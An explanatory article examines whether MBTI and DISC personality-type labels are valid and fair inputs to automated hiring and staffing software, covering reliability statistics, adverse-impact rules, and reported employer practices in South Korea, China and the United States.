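# Personality-type labels in automated hiring and staffing: validity and fairness

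## What personality types are and how a selection tool is judged

A personality type groups people by broad habits of thought and behavior. The best-known types are the sixteen four-letter codes of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), such as INFP or ESTJ. Many firms also use the four styles of DISC, a family of questionnaires that describe people by dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness. Employers mostly use these labels in training and coaching, but some also keep them in applicant and staff records, where software can act on them.

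Suppose a woman applies for a bookkeeping job and her record lists her personality type as "INFP". A manager believes that people whose code ends in J are orderly, so the hiring software keeps only those applicants and rejects her before a recruiter opens her record. At another firm, a staffing program moves a worker off a client team because he is also listed as INFP and the team already has several introverts. Both are automated workforce decisions, meaning decisions about hiring, team assignment or reassignment that software makes or strongly shapes.

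Validity concerns whether the letters help predict how well the woman would keep books. Fairness concerns whether the rule shuts out some groups more than others, and whether anything justifies that. These are separate questions, because a useless rule may affect all groups equally, and a rule that does predict something may still turn away far more women than men.

### The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator

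The MBTI is a questionnaire that people fill in about themselves. The Myers-Briggs Company, its publisher, describes four pairs of opposite "preferences", with a letter for each side:

- Extraversion or introversion (E or I): a person draws energy from the outer world of people and things, or from an inner world of thoughts and feelings.
- Sensing or intuition (S or N): a person trusts concrete, practical information, or connections and possibilities.
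- Thinking or feeling (T or F): a person decides by objective logic, or by the effect on people and the fit with personal values.
- Judging or perceiving (J or P): a person likes order and closure, or likes to stay spontaneous and keep options open.

Choosing one letter from each of the four pairs gives 16 types. The letters stand for preferences, not abilities. In the publisher's example, someone who prefers introversion may be very good at public speaking but find it more tiring.

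The scheme began with an American mother and daughter, Katharine Cook Briggs and Isabel Briggs Myers. Neither was a psychologist. Briggs had a degree in agriculture and Myers had one in political science. According to The Myers-Briggs Company's *The history of the MBTI® assessment*, Briggs became interested in personality differences after she met Myers's future husband and noticed how differently he saw the world. The Myers & Briggs Foundation writes that she was already working on her own personality system when *Psychological Types*, by the Swiss psychiatrist Carl Jung, came out in English in 1923. Jung had discussed three of the four pairs at length. Briggs and Myers added the fourth, judging–perceiving, which was only implicit in his book. The first form of the questionnaire dates from 1943, and the Educational Testing Service, a large American test publisher, published a research version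 in 1962. Around two million people now take the MBTI each year.

The way answers are converted into letters has changed over time, which matters to anyone whose record holds an old result. The Myers-Briggs Company's *Comparing the MBTI® Form G & Form M* describes two earlier versions. Form G, the older one, had 94 questions that counted toward type. Scoring added up the points for each side of a pair, and the side with more points supplied the letter. Ties went to I, N, F and P, so a person who came out exactly even on all four pairs got the same INFP code as someone who leaned hard toward all four letters. Form G also scored the thinking–feeling pair differently for men and women, so the same answers could in principle earn a man and a woman different letters. Form M dropped that practice and replaced addition with item response theory, a statistical method that takes account of how sharply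 each question separates people near the midpoint. Ties then became rare.

The current form has 92 questions and uses latent class analysis, which treats the two sides of a pair as hidden groups and estimates which group a person belongs to from their whole pattern of answers. Respondents see a Probability Index between 50 and 100 alongside each letter. According to The Myers-Briggs Company's *The MBTI® Global Assessment* (2024), an index of 89 toward extraversion means an 89 percent chance of scoring toward extraversion again on a retest.

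That figure applies to one letter, and the chance of keeping all four is lower. If the pairs vary independently, someone with an index of 89 on every pair, which the company classes as "very likely", has about a 63 percent chance (0.89⁴) of getting the same four-letter code on a second sitting.

The scored result is also meant to be provisional. The publisher's guidelines call for a feedback session, online or with a certified practitioner, in which people read the type descriptions and decide which fits them best. A four-letter database field holds neither the index nor any doubts the person voiced in that session. The publisher rules out using the MBTI to hire people or place them in teams and roles.

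### DISC and the Big Five

DISC is based on the American psychologist William Moulton Marston's 1928 book *Emotions of Normal People*. Marston described four emotional responses, which depend on whether people find their surroundings favorable or hostile and whether they feel in control of them. Dominance is an active response to a hostile setting, and inducement is an active response to a friendly one. Compliance and submission are the passive counterparts. Marston never built a test. In the 1950s the industrial psychologist Walter Clarke turned these ideas into an adjective checklist to help businesses choose employees, and John Geier later developed Clarke's work into a profile that became one of the main commercial versions. Several publishers now sell DISC questionnaires, with no single standard version, and they usually replace Marston's last three terms with the gentler influence,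 steadiness and conscientiousness. Some versions make people choose between descriptions such as "bold" and "patient". These choices show which style is stronger within one person, but not whether that person is bolder than another applicant, which an employer would want to know when comparing them.

The Big Five, the trait model that researchers use most, measures openness (curiosity and a taste for new ideas), conscientiousness (order and persistence), extraversion, agreeableness, and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel negative emotions). A Big Five questionnaire places each person on a scale for each trait, often as a percentile, so the 70th percentile for extraversion means scoring higher than 70 percent of a comparison group. Extraversion roughly corresponds to the MBTI's E–I pair, openness to S–N, agreeableness to T–F, and conscientiousness to J–P. Neuroticism has no MBTI counterpart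 because it played no part in the theories of Jung or Myers.

### Labels and scores

A type label is a category and a trait score is a position on a scale, so converting a score to a label loses information. For example, three invented people each answer 21 either-or questions about extraversion and introversion, and each question counts one point. Dana chooses the extraverted answer 11 times, Luis 10 times and Priya 21 times.

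Dana and Priya are both labeled E and Luis is labeled I, but Dana's score is one answer away from Luis's and ten away from Priya's. A rule that admits only E people treats Dana and Priya the same and rejects Luis, although reading one question differently on another day would have let him in. On the current MBTI, Dana and Luis would both have an index not far above 50, so either would have a nearly even chance of getting the other letter on a second sitting.

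Defenders of types reply that, in type theory, the two sides of a pair differ in kind, not degree. Kerwin (2016), an MBTI practitioner, compares the questions to asking people whether they are right- or left-handed, rather than how much they use each hand. On this view, the MBTI sorts people into types rather than measuring how strong their preferences are, and a "very clear" result means only that a person is sure of the preference.

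The comparison with handedness works if people fall into two groups with few in between, because a cut-off placed in the gap then separates few people who are alike. If scores instead cluster around the middle, as heights do, the cut-off falls in the most crowded part of the scale, and pairs like Dana and Luis are common. Which of these is true is an empirical question. Either way, the publisher says employers use trait questionnaires rather than type questionnaires for selection partly because trait questionnaires can compare people.

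Whether an employer has a label or a score depends on what its software stores, not on the brand of the questionnaire. Software that takes a Big Five percentile and stores "low extraversion" for everyone below the 50th percentile has turned a trait score into a type label, and two people with nearly the same score can get different labels.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement, such as whether a person who retakes a test gets a similar result. The U.S. Department of Labor's testing guide for employers lists common reasons why results may differ: the person is tired or anxious, the room is noisy, a second version of the test has slightly harder questions, or two raters disagree. Testers express reliability as a number from 0 (pure chance) to 1 (no random error). The guide rates 0.90 and above as excellent and warns that a test below 0.70 may have limited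 use. Test-retest reliability comes from giving the same people the test twice. Internal consistency, which publishers often report as well, is the degree to which the questions on one scale measure the same thing on a single occasion, so it does not measure change over time.

Reliability also determines how far to trust one person's score. The usual margin around a score, the standard error of measurement, is the standard deviation (the spread of the group's scores) times the square root of one minus the reliability. With a standard deviation of 10 points and a reliability of 0.91, the margin is 10 × √0.09, or 3 points. A person who scores 51 probably has a "true" score between 48 and 54, a range that includes a cut-off at 50. So even an excellent scale gives doubtful labels to people near the cut-off.

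Validity is the more important property for an employer. It concerns what a test measures and what an employer may conclude from the result, and it is always specific to a purpose and a group of people. Showing that a questionnaire is valid for prompting people to reflect on how they work does not show that it can identify good bookkeepers. Predictive validity, which matters most here, is how well a score predicts a later outcome such as job performance. To assess it, researchers test people, wait until they have been in the job for some time, and compare the scores with a measure of their work, often a supervisor's rating.

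The result of that comparison is the validity coefficient, the correlation between selection score and job performance. A value of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Values in between are harder to interpret, so the table below explains three of them. The second column is the square of the coefficient. The third gives the chance that the higher scorer of two randomly chosen applicants is the better worker, assuming that scores and performance both follow a bell curve. The last column gives the Labor Department guide's assessment of a single test with that coefficient.

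| Validity coefficient | Share of differences in performance that the score accounts for | Higher scorer is the better worker | Guide's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 53 times in 100 | unlikely to be useful |
| 0.3 | 9% | 60 times in 100 | likely to be useful |
| 0.5 | 25% | 67 times in 100 | very beneficial |

Ranking accuracy looks poor even at a validity of 0.5, but an employer who hires hundreds of people gains from a modest edge repeated many times. An individual applicant gets only one decision, and at 0.3 the tool ranks two applicants in the wrong order 40 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin flip. A single test is unlikely to do much better because job success depends on so many things. The U.S. Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, puts the practical ceiling at about 0.50 in *Designing an Assessment Strategy* and considers 0.30 or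 more useful in most circumstances.

A score loses some of its predictive power when it is turned into a label. If scores follow a bell curve and an employer splits them at the middle, the correlation with any outcome shrinks to about 0.8 times its original size (the exact factor is the square root of 2/π). A trait score with a coefficient of 0.30 would drop to about 0.24 as a two-way label, even if the trait suits the job.

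A tool can be reliable without being valid. Two careful measurements of an adult's height agree almost perfectly, but height doesn't help an employer choose a bookkeeper. A tool cannot be valid, however, unless it is to some degree reliable. If a questionnaire gave people a random letter at each sitting, the letter could not predict their work. According to OPM, reliability "places a limit on validity". The validity coefficient cannot exceed the square root of the reliability, so a test with a reliability of 0.81 could have a validity of at most 0.90, and its validity could be 0. A vendor's reliability figure therefore doesn't show whether a test predicts job performance.

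### Adverse impact

Selection rates are used to assess fairness between groups. A group's selection rate is the number of its members selected divided by the number who applied. Adverse impact is a markedly lower selection rate for one group than for another, whether or not the employer intended it. The impact ratio measures this gap by dividing one group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate.

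Suppose 100 women and 60 men apply for jobs, and the software keeps only those with a J in their code. Thirty women and 27 men pass, which is 30 percent of the women and 45 percent of the men. The impact ratio is the women's rate divided by the men's, or about 0.67. Under the "four-fifths rule" in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), which American regulators have long used, a rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Here, 36 women would have had to pass to reach that line. The National Law Review reports that the federal job-discrimination agency, the EEOC, plans to rescind its guidelines on the subject.

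The ratio is a rough measure, especially with few applicants. If ten women and ten men apply and the employer selects four women and five men, the ratio is 0.80. If the employer selects one fewer woman, the ratio falls to 0.60.

A low impact ratio does not by itself rule out a selection tool, but the employer must then show that the tool is job-related. An employer whose type rule has a validity coefficient near zero cannot show this. A good ratio also has limits, because the four-fifths rule compares people by race, sex and ethnicity, not by personality type. An employer could reject every applicant typed as an introvert and still have a perfect impact ratio of 1 if introverts were equally common in all the groups the rule compares.

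## How employers and software use type labels

The program that turned away the INFP bookkeeper applied one rule to one field in her record. A type label can also affect a decision in four less obvious ways, and the evidence that employers use them is stronger for some than for others.

### Five routes into a decision

The bookkeeper was rejected by a hard filter, which removes everyone whose code is not on a permitted list, regardless of the rest of their record. Twenty years of clean audits would not have helped her. Employers in South Korea and China have openly set conditions like this, although in the reported cases a person rather than software seems to have applied them. Employers there also reject applicants over online personality tests. A job seeker told China Youth Daily, in *When Job Hunting Meets the "Personality Hurdle"* (2026), that a state-owned aerospace firm treated a test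 from the vendor Beisen as its "gold standard" and dropped anyone who failed. It is unclear from his account whether that test produces types or trait scores.

A weighted score is less strict than a filter. The employer gives each item in the record a number of points and sets a pass mark. Suppose experience earns up to 50 points, a skills test up to 40, and a code ending in J a flat 10, with a pass mark of 75. The bookkeeper gets 40 for experience and 32 for the test, so she fails with 72. With a J she would have had 82. An applicant with 45 and 36 passes with or without a J. The label changes the result only for applicants near the pass mark, so its effect is harder to spot than a filter's. Employers could score type letters this way, but the public cases include no documented example.

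To build a trained model, developers supply records of past applicants, including their types and an outcome such as whether a manager hired them. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the model reproduces those outcomes as closely as it can, and the model then scores new applicants. If managers used to favor J types, a model trained on their choices will favor them too, even though no one wrote a rule about J. Sattar (2025), in *A personality-informed candidate recommendation framework for recruitment using MBTI typology*, describes a system that combines MBTI types with machine learning to recommend candidates. The paper shows that researchers have designed such a tool, but not that any employer hires with one.

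A team-building program can use the label as a constraint. It looks for the assignment of workers to teams that best covers the skills each project needs, and rejects any assignment that breaks a rule such as "no more than two introverts per team". Under such a rule, the worker in the earlier example who lost his client team could have been removed even if he was its most skilled member. Researchers have built programs that form teams by personality (their methods are covered with the team experiments), but reports of companies assigning staff this way are much harder to find.

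The last route needs no programming. A manager can paste staff notes into a chatbot, including one that reads "INFP, quiet in meetings", and ask who should join a project or lose a job. Nobody has set a weight for the label, so the manager can't look one up afterwards. Managers do consult chatbots about such decisions, but it is unknown whether they paste in type labels.

The evidence is skewed toward practices that outsiders can see. Anyone can photograph a job advertisement that bars ENTJs, but scoring rules and prompts stay inside the company. The graduates China Youth Daily interviewed during the autumn hiring season for *Excessive Job Assessments Are Wearing Applicants Out* (2026) all said they found nothing on the assessment pages about how the results would affect their chances. One student in Shanghai was rejected as she stood up after a timed quiz, which suggests that no recruiter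 had looked at her answers. The quiz had right answers and was not a personality test, but an applicant rejected on personality learns no more than she did.

### The publisher's rule and what a stored label loses

The publisher's rule covers all five routes. The Myers-Briggs Company says the MBTI should not be used to select job candidates, decide internal job placement, choose members of teams or task forces, or assign people to roles or functions. It also cites the Myers & Briggs Foundation's position that it is unethical to make applicants take the questionnaire if the results will be used to screen people out. In the company's *Should personality assessments be used in hiring?*, Sherrie Haynie, a director there, writes that trait measures generally suit selection when there is evidence that they predict performance, and that no personality test should be the only basis for a hiring decision.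 The company has a commercial interest in this advice, since it also sells the California Psychological Inventory, the trait test she uses as her example.

The company gives four reasons for the rule:

- The questions are transparent. Anyone who reads a little about the four pairs can tell which pair a question concerns and answer to suit the job.
- The questionnaire has no lie scale, a set of questions that catches people who present themselves too favorably. ATD's *Never Use the MBTI Assessment for Hiring or Selection* (2022), from an association of workplace trainers, gives the example "I am never late". People who agree with most statements of that sort are probably painting too good a picture.
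- A preference is not a skill, and people can learn to act outside their preferences.
- Because people confirm their own type in feedback, an applicant could simply settle on the one the hiring manager wants.

Transparent questions and the lack of a lie scale do little harm in a workshop, because participants have no job to win by faking their answers. The feedback session also protects participants, since they can change a result that looks wrong to them.

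Most of that protection is lost when software reads the letters from a database. The program cannot tell whether the bookkeeper confirmed INFP with a practitioner, copied it from a free website or picked it to please an earlier employer. The questionnaire does not flag dishonest answers, so the program cannot check for them. A rule that looks for E treats a preference as skill with customers, and the person it screens out has no session in which to object. Someone who answered honestly in a team workshop had no reason to guard against a later staffing program, and ATD argues that widespread use in selection would break the trust that the workshops depend on.

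The MBTI's publisher adds that no meaningful studies have tested whether the questionnaire predicts job performance, and it considers this appropriate because the MBTI was never meant for selection. Employers who hire by type therefore have no validity evidence from the publisher to support their decisions.

Customers agree to the ban on hiring use, and according to ATD the publisher investigates reported misuse and may withdraw the right to buy its products. That threat doesn't work on an employer who only asks applicants to type four letters into a form, because the employer buys nothing from the publisher. The applicants may have got their letters from an unofficial quiz. Some official advice also contradicts the ban, as when MyCareersFuture, the Singapore government's job portal, presents the MBTI and DiSC to employers as tests that improve candidate screening.

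### Requests for types in South Korea

South Korea has the best-documented cases, most of them from 2020 to 2022. In 2020, LS Cable & System began asking applicants to include their personality type in their application essays, and the food company Ourhome followed in 2021. In October 2021, Kang reported in *Introduce Yourself Using MBTI* on a food distributor whose job advertisement listed the types it preferred.

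The Kyunghyang Shinmun article *Companies Hiring Part-Time and Full-time Employees with MBTI* identified eight businesses that set type conditions on three online portals for part-time jobs on January 27, 2022. All were restaurants or cafés, and most wanted extraverts (E types). One café in Seoul's Mapo district asked for extraverts and barred ENTJs and ESFJs. A café owner said extraverts adapt faster to a busy shop, but offered no evidence for this prediction about performance. The article does not give the total number of advertisements on the portals, so it is unclear how common such conditions were.

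Hwang's *ESFJ Types Are Not Eligible* reports that in February 2022 Suhyup Bank began requiring applicants to state their MBTI type, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and explain which area of the bank's work suited them on that basis. The bank said the answer was not an absolute factor in hiring. That rules out a hard filter, but the answer could still count toward a score or influence a reader's opinion. Applicants assumed it would count, and some wondered on job forums whether to invent a type the bank would like. By October 2022, some public enterprises were also asking for MBTI results in application essays, according to Lee's *A Society Addicted to MBTI*.

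More recent Korean reporting concerns automated tests in general. In a June column in the newspaper Segye Ilbo, Hwang Gye-sik (2026) wrote that AI-based personality and aptitude tests, or competency tests, had become an almost universal requirement in corporate hiring. The column gives no count, and such tests do not necessarily sort people into types.

### Requests for types in China

Evidence from China consists mostly of individual accounts. In 2022, Bai Shu, a 23-year-old graduate, told Sixth Tone, in *Young Chinese Obsess Over Myers–Briggs Type Indicator, the 60s American Personality Test*, that a leading bank had rejected her and given her type, ENTJ, as the reason. She withdrew her other applications, which also listed her type. The chief executive of a small company in Tianjin told the same outlet that she asks applicants for their type to get to know them faster, but does not filter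 by it because people can deliberately change their answers.

Wang Xi, who works in human resources at an online company in Shanghai, told Beijing Review (2023) that MBTI results were "a reference, rather than criteria", but also called them a very efficient way of choosing from a large number of candidates. It's hard to see how results could be used to choose candidates without being criteria. Zhang's *The Myers-Briggs test is wildly popular in China* describes a part-time job advertisement that stated a preference for ENFPs. The interviewer explained that the post involved constant communication, which recharges ENFPs and exhausts introverts. This explanation is close to the publisher's account of the E–I pair, but it is a claim about who tires and doesn't address who does the job well.

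Sixth Tone's *China's MBTI Obsession Has Gone Too Far, Academics Say* (2024) covers a paper by two scholars who interviewed a dozen young people and urged employers not to base hiring decisions on type alone. A job seeker in the article recalled that interviewers for a media job asked her type and wrote "ENTP" in her profile without comment. What happened to the note is unknown, but software could later read a label recorded this way. By 2024, some companies had started selling tutoring to help applicants match the type employers wanted.

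Deep News's *Extroverts Preferred, Introverts Need Not Apply* (November 2025) listed the MBTI and DISC among the common tools in Chinese hiring. In Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *Have Personality Tests Become a New "Hidden Threshold"?* (November 2025), labor lawyers and scholars objected, and several argued that rejecting people on a test result alone may be unlawful discrimination, a question for the section on law. A commentator in China Education Daily's *Don't Let Job Hunting Become a Quiz Marathon* (2026) complained that some firms still let the personality test alone rule out an applicant. The commentator also said that the software marks applicants down for inconsistent answers and that answering too fast can set off a cheating alert.

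China Youth Daily's July 2026 interviews come closest to showing how often employers require personality tests. One applicant sent her résumé to more than 100 state-owned companies in the 2025 hiring season, and about 80 required a test. She is one person applying to one kind of employer, and she did not say how many of the tests reported a type. The interviews also show that firms treat results differently. Two other large state-owned companies gave the test only after the interview. At one, a recruiter phoned an applicant to say he had failed, then sent him new questionnaires until he passed. An ENFP applicant described routinely answering as an ESTJ, the type nicknamed the "executive".

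Wei Qingwang, a psychologist at Renmin University, described to the newspaper a company where 85 percent of staff tested as ESTJ. The company may have attracted such people, the staff may have known which type it wanted and faked their answers, or years in the job may have changed how they behave. One round of test results cannot show which explanation is right. It is also impossible to know whether Bai would otherwise have got the job, even if the bank told her its real reason for rejecting her. No case report tracks how well people hired by type did their jobs.

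### Bridgewater

Bridgewater Associates, the American hedge fund Ray Dalio founded in 1975, kept its employees' MBTI types alongside software for managing staff. Accounts of this practice come from three sides that sometimes disagree.

What is known about the firm's use of the MBTI comes from former staff. In *Managers Are Missing Out On The Most Important Part Of Personality Tests*, which Government Executive ran in October 2017, a former employee who spent a year at the firm wrote that every new hire took the MBTI, among other tests. The firm shared the results on a "baseball card", a profile of each person's strengths, weaknesses and dispositions that all colleagues could see. Colleagues told each other their four-letter types before almost anything else, then began to qualify them. For example, an extravert might like being alone, or a thinking type might take criticism badly. The writer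 found those conversations useful but the letters themselves nearly meaningless.

Most of the numbers on the cards came from peer ratings. According to a profile in Financial Advisor, employees used iPads to grade one another on qualities such as "Assertive & Open-Minded". The firm called each grade a Dot and had collected about 3 million of them, or some 2,000 per employee. Software weighted each Dot by the rater's "believability", or how far the firm trusted their judgment. Each card showed ratings on about 75 attributes. Another program, the Combinator, used the Dots to help choose people for jobs.

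Morris (2016), in *The World's Biggest Hedge Fund is Embedding Its Founder's Brain in an Algorithm*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Bridgewater was building a system to automate Dalio's management philosophy. David Ferrucci, who had led IBM's Watson team, oversaw the project. The system would take in peer reviews and employee testing, assign people to specific tasks, and guide hiring, firing and promotion. The testing could include the MBTI, which the firm gave to everyone, but the report does not name it.

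The firm says its systems support human judgment as GPS supplements a driver's own sense of direction, according to *Your boss is your laptop*, a student essay published by Harvard. Dalio says that anyone may criticize anyone, himself included, and the company says that other believable employees can overrule him, but former employees told Financial Advisor that everyone had to do things his way. Daria Rose, an intern in 2017 and 2018, said a friend got a bad Dot for throwing a bottle into the wrong bin, but she also credited the ratings with shortening speeches in meetings and improving her work. Pringle (2024), in *Intern at Ray Dalio's Bridgewater Associates says she was rated on a 'microscopic' level*, could not confirm whether the system survived Dalio's handover to a new chief executive in 2023.

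In these accounts, Bridgewater employees' MBTI types appeared on cards that colleagues read and discussed. None of the accounts describes the software moving, promoting or dismissing anyone because of a type.

### Software that recommends staffing changes and layoffs

In an earlier case, a manager used personality-style data to help carry out a staffing change. *Is Software Better at Managing People Than You Are?* (Alsever, 2016) describes Team Space, an app that engineers at the technology company Cisco built for its managers. Each employee took a 15-minute multiple-choice test, and managers could read an algorithm's assessment of the result. A Cisco vice president in Britain used the app for advice on how to talk to a stubborn manager about a reorganization. The app helped her persuade him, but she made the decision herself.

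In July 2025, the career website Resume Builder surveyed 1,342 American managers. About 60 percent relied on AI for decisions about the people who report to them, and 20 percent let AI decide without human input often or all the time (Law and the Workplace, *Survey of Managers Highlights the Widespread Use and Potential Risks of Unsanctioned AI Use*, 2025). Among the managers who relied on AI for these decisions, 78 percent did so for raises, 77 percent for promotions and 66 percent for layoffs (Fortune, *Your manager might be asking AI whether or not they should fire you*, 2025). About 40 percent of all the managers surveyed therefore used AI for layoff decisions (0.66 × 0.60). The answers do not show how the managers used AI, as Axios pointed out in *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* (2025). Some may have used a chatbot to tidy notes for a performance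 review, and others may have asked it whom to lay off.

A year later another résumé website published *3 in 5 Managers Use AI to Decide Who Gets Laid Off* (2026), based on an online panel of 1,000 American managers at companies with more than 500 employees. Its headline figure of 59 percent needs care, because the survey admitted only managers who already used AI for decisions about their staff. The fair comparison is with Resume Builder's 66 percent, so the two surveys give no sign that the practice grew, though their samples differ. This one did ask what the AI takes into account in layoffs:

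| Factor | Share of managers using AI for layoffs who have it consider the factor |
|---|---|
| Performance and productivity scores | 80% |
| Attendance | 57% |
| Salary or cost | 42% |
| Whether AI could do the job | 34% |
| Tenure | 32% |
| Frequent sick days or medical leave | 31% |
| Paid time off | 23% |
| Age | 14% |

Personality does not appear among the published factors. The questionnaire may not have offered it as an answer, so its absence is weak evidence that managers do not consider it.

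Vendors describe similar inputs. In November 2026, Michael Ioffe, chief executive of the startup Arist, predicted that within a few years AI agents would recommend most major corporate changes, including layoffs, and an executive would make the final decision. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Is Coming for More Than Your Job* (2026), Arist's agents already interview employees and weigh their answers against tenure, performance and past engagement scores. That list does not include personality either. Other vendors do supply personality labels, and some, such as Crystal and Humantic AI, infer them without a questionnaire. The audits section examines those products.

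### How common the tests are

Surveys about the MBTI itself have mostly polled the general public. *Personality tests become hugely popular among young Koreans* (Lee, 2022), *Trust the MBTI, but Not for Hiring* (DIODEO, 2022), and *MBTI Replacing Blood Types* (Asia Economy) report three such surveys from South Korea.

| Who asked, and when | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hankook Research, December 2021 | 1,000 adults | More than half had taken the MBTI |
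| Job sites Albamon and JobKorea, published March 2022 | 612 students, workers and job seekers | 61.3% opposed testing applicants or asking for their type |
| Embrain Trend Monitor, published May 2023 | 1,000 adults aged 19 to 59 | 78.3% had been asked their type by someone |

Only the second survey was about hiring, and it measured opinion rather than practice. Three-quarters of its respondents mostly or entirely believed MBTI results, so opposition did not come only from skeptics. Of those opposed, 81.1 percent feared prejudice against certain types and 53.3 percent thought applicants would fake the type a company wanted. Among the 38.7 percent in favor, about four in ten thought it would help pick people suited to the job. None of the three surveys included a question for employers about whether they select by type.

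Figures on employers' use of tests usually cover every kind of personality test and often skills tests as well. Burleigh (2025), in *Gen Alpha may never have to write a résumé*, reported that over 75 percent of employers use "personality and skills tests" in hiring, that about 80 percent of the Fortune 500 use personality tests, and that more than 80 million Americans complete an employment-related quiz each year. The last figure is nearly half the American labor force, which is easier to believe if many of the quizzes test skills. The test seller Truity, in *What To Do if a Company Wants a Personality Test as Part of a Job Application*, cites a 2025 report by TestGorilla, another testing company, that 23 percent of hiring staff use self-report tests such as personality tests. The 75 and 23 percent figures probably differ largely because they cover different kinds of tests.

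Another popular estimate is that 60 to 70 percent of Americans have taken a personality test as job applicants. *Screening Out Neurodiversity* repeats this figure from a 2021 source. It describes a lifetime experience, so it cannot be compared with the yearly figures. Asia Economy, in *Companies Prioritizing 'MBTI' Over Specs*, cited a New York Times estimate that 100 million workers worldwide are tested each year. If that is roughly right, the official MBTI's two million takers a year, in and out of work, make up at most 2 percent of the total, and only some of their results reach a hiring manager. The publisher's count excludes type labels from free websites, which may be the ones that Korean and Chinese applicants most often write on their forms.

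## Measurement studies: does a person keep the same type?

A staffing program that uses the "INFP" in a worker's record treats the code as lasting. Researchers test whether it lasts by giving people the same questionnaire twice. MBTI scores are about as stable as those of the personality tests psychologists favor, yet around half of the people who retake the questionnaire get a different four-letter code. Both findings are correct, and they differ because scoring turns a position on a scale into a letter.

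### How steady the scores are

Each letter is based on a continuous score for how far a person's answers lean to one side. The Myers-Briggs Company reports that in a global sample of 16,773 people, the internal consistency of these scores was 0.89 for extraversion–introversion (E–I), 0.87 for sensing–intuition (S–N), 0.89 for thinking–feeling (T–F) and 0.88 for judging–perceiving (J–P). All four are just under 0.90, the threshold for "excellent" in the Labor Department guide.

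The publisher compared the scores of 1,721 adults who answered the current form twice, up to 15 weeks apart. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.86 for E–I, 0.83 for S–N, 0.82 for T–F and 0.81 for J–P. Correlations were about as high for people who waited seven to 15 weeks as for those who waited six weeks or less. If personalities were slowly changing, the longer gap should have produced lower correlations, so most of the variation probably comes from the measurement itself, for example because people were in a different mood or read a question differently.

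These figures compare well with those of rival tests. The *MBTI Form M Manual Supplement* (Schaubhut, Herk and Thompson, 2009) lists three-month retest correlations of 0.75 to 0.83 for the NEO-FFI, a widely used Big Five questionnaire. For DISC it gives internal consistency, between 0.69 and 0.85, but no retest figure.

They also checked whether the previous version of the MBTI, Form M, worked equally well across American ethnic groups, with 200 people in each. The E–I scale was almost equally consistent across the groups. The consistency of the S–N scale varied more, from 0.89 among white respondents to 0.83 among African American and Latino respondents and 0.80 among Pacific Islanders. These values are all respectable, but lower reliability means a wider margin of error around each score. If the gap is real, an S–N cut-off misclassifies somewhat more people in some groups than in others.

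The weakest retest results come from the same supplement. They cover 409 people who took Form M twice between 2004 and 2008. With all intervals combined, the correlations ranged from 0.67 to 0.73. The publisher's fact page describes the lowest and highest values in the data, 0.57 and 0.81, as four-year reliabilities, but both come from people who retook the questionnaire within a year. People who choose to retake a test may be those who doubted their first result, which would lower these correlations.

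There is less evidence from outside the company. According to the Myers & Briggs Foundation's *Reliability and Validity of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator Instrument*, Capraro and Capraro's 2002 pooling of MBTI reliability studies found values mostly between 0.80 and 0.87, but the T–F scale fell as low as 0.64, below the 0.70 that testers usually treat as the minimum. In 2025, Erford and colleagues pooled 193 studies that used Form M between 1999 and 2024. Only ten reported internal consistency, with pooled values of 0.845 to 0.921. The Myers & Briggs Foundation's *A 25-Year Review and Psychometric Synthesis of the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator* notes that the manual's were the only retest studies in the sample, and that the analysis did not include several from the early 2000s. Claims about how long people keep their type therefore rest largely on the publisher's own data, which makes it more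 significant that those data support the critics on the central point.

### The claim that half of people change type in five weeks

Critics often write that half of people get a different type when they retake the MBTI after five weeks. Kerwin, in *Creating Clarity*, traced this claim to a 1993 critique by David Pittenger, who took the figure from a 1979 study by Howes and Carskadon on whether changes of mood affect MBTI results. That study used Form G or an older version of the questionnaire, though it is unclear which. Kerwin objected that critics were quoting decades-old data about a form nobody had sold since 1998. He asked them to use data on the current version, then Form M, on which 65 percent of people kept all four letters after four weeks.

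That objection was fair when it was made, but the publisher has since replaced Form M. *United States (North American English) Supplement to the MBTI Manual* (Schaubhut, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) reports results for 236 Americans who retook the current version within 15 weeks: 51 percent kept all four letters, 39 percent kept three, 9 percent kept two and 2 percent kept one. A 1996 study cited in EBSCO's *Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI)* also found that half of people kept their type when retested within nine months. The old figure therefore still holds on new data. Clearer Thinking's *MBTI-Style Personality Tests* (2025), an overview from a website that offers its own free test, misreads the American results as 59 people out of 101 changing type. The numbers are percentages that add up to 101 because of rounding, and about half of people changed type.

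The Form M result looks like an outlier. Its four-week retest correlations were 0.94 to 0.97, and those in later samples were much lower. Among 70 people who retook the same form within three weeks, the correlations were 0.65 to 0.81. The reviewer Hess, quoted by Salem Press, found "a comforting degree of stability of classification" in the Form M results. That description is reasonable if 65 percent of people keep the same type, but harder to apply if only 51 percent do.

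The publisher responds that whole-type agreement should be compared with chance. If all sixteen types were equally common, two random types would match 6.25 percent of the time, and the observed rate of about 50 percent would be eight times chance. The types vary in frequency, though. In the American sample, 17.6 percent of people were ISTJ and 1.8 percent ENTJ, and two people picked at random would share a type about 8.6 percent of the time, so the observed rate is about six times chance. Either multiple shows that the letters carry some information, but an employer who rejects someone over a letter needs a higher standard than beating chance.

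### From a steady score to an unsteady letter

A correlation of 0.83 sounds high, and a reader might expect it to mean that few people change letters. How many actually do depends on where people sit relative to the cut-off. If scores follow a bell curve and the cut-off is in the middle, the chance of getting the same letter twice is

1 − arccos(r)/π

where r is the retest correlation and arccos(r) is the angle whose cosine is r.

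The reason is geometric. If both scores are scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the second score equals r times the first plus an independent random part. Each person can then be plotted as a point, with the first score on the horizontal axis and the random part, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, on the vertical axis. Because the two are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, the cloud of points is round. One line through the center separates the people who got E at the first sitting from those who got I, and a second line does the same for the second sitting. The angle between the lines is arccos(r), and the people whose letter changed fall in the two opposite wedges between them. Since the cloud is round, the share of people in the wedges equals the wedges' share of the full circle, which is arccos(r)/π.

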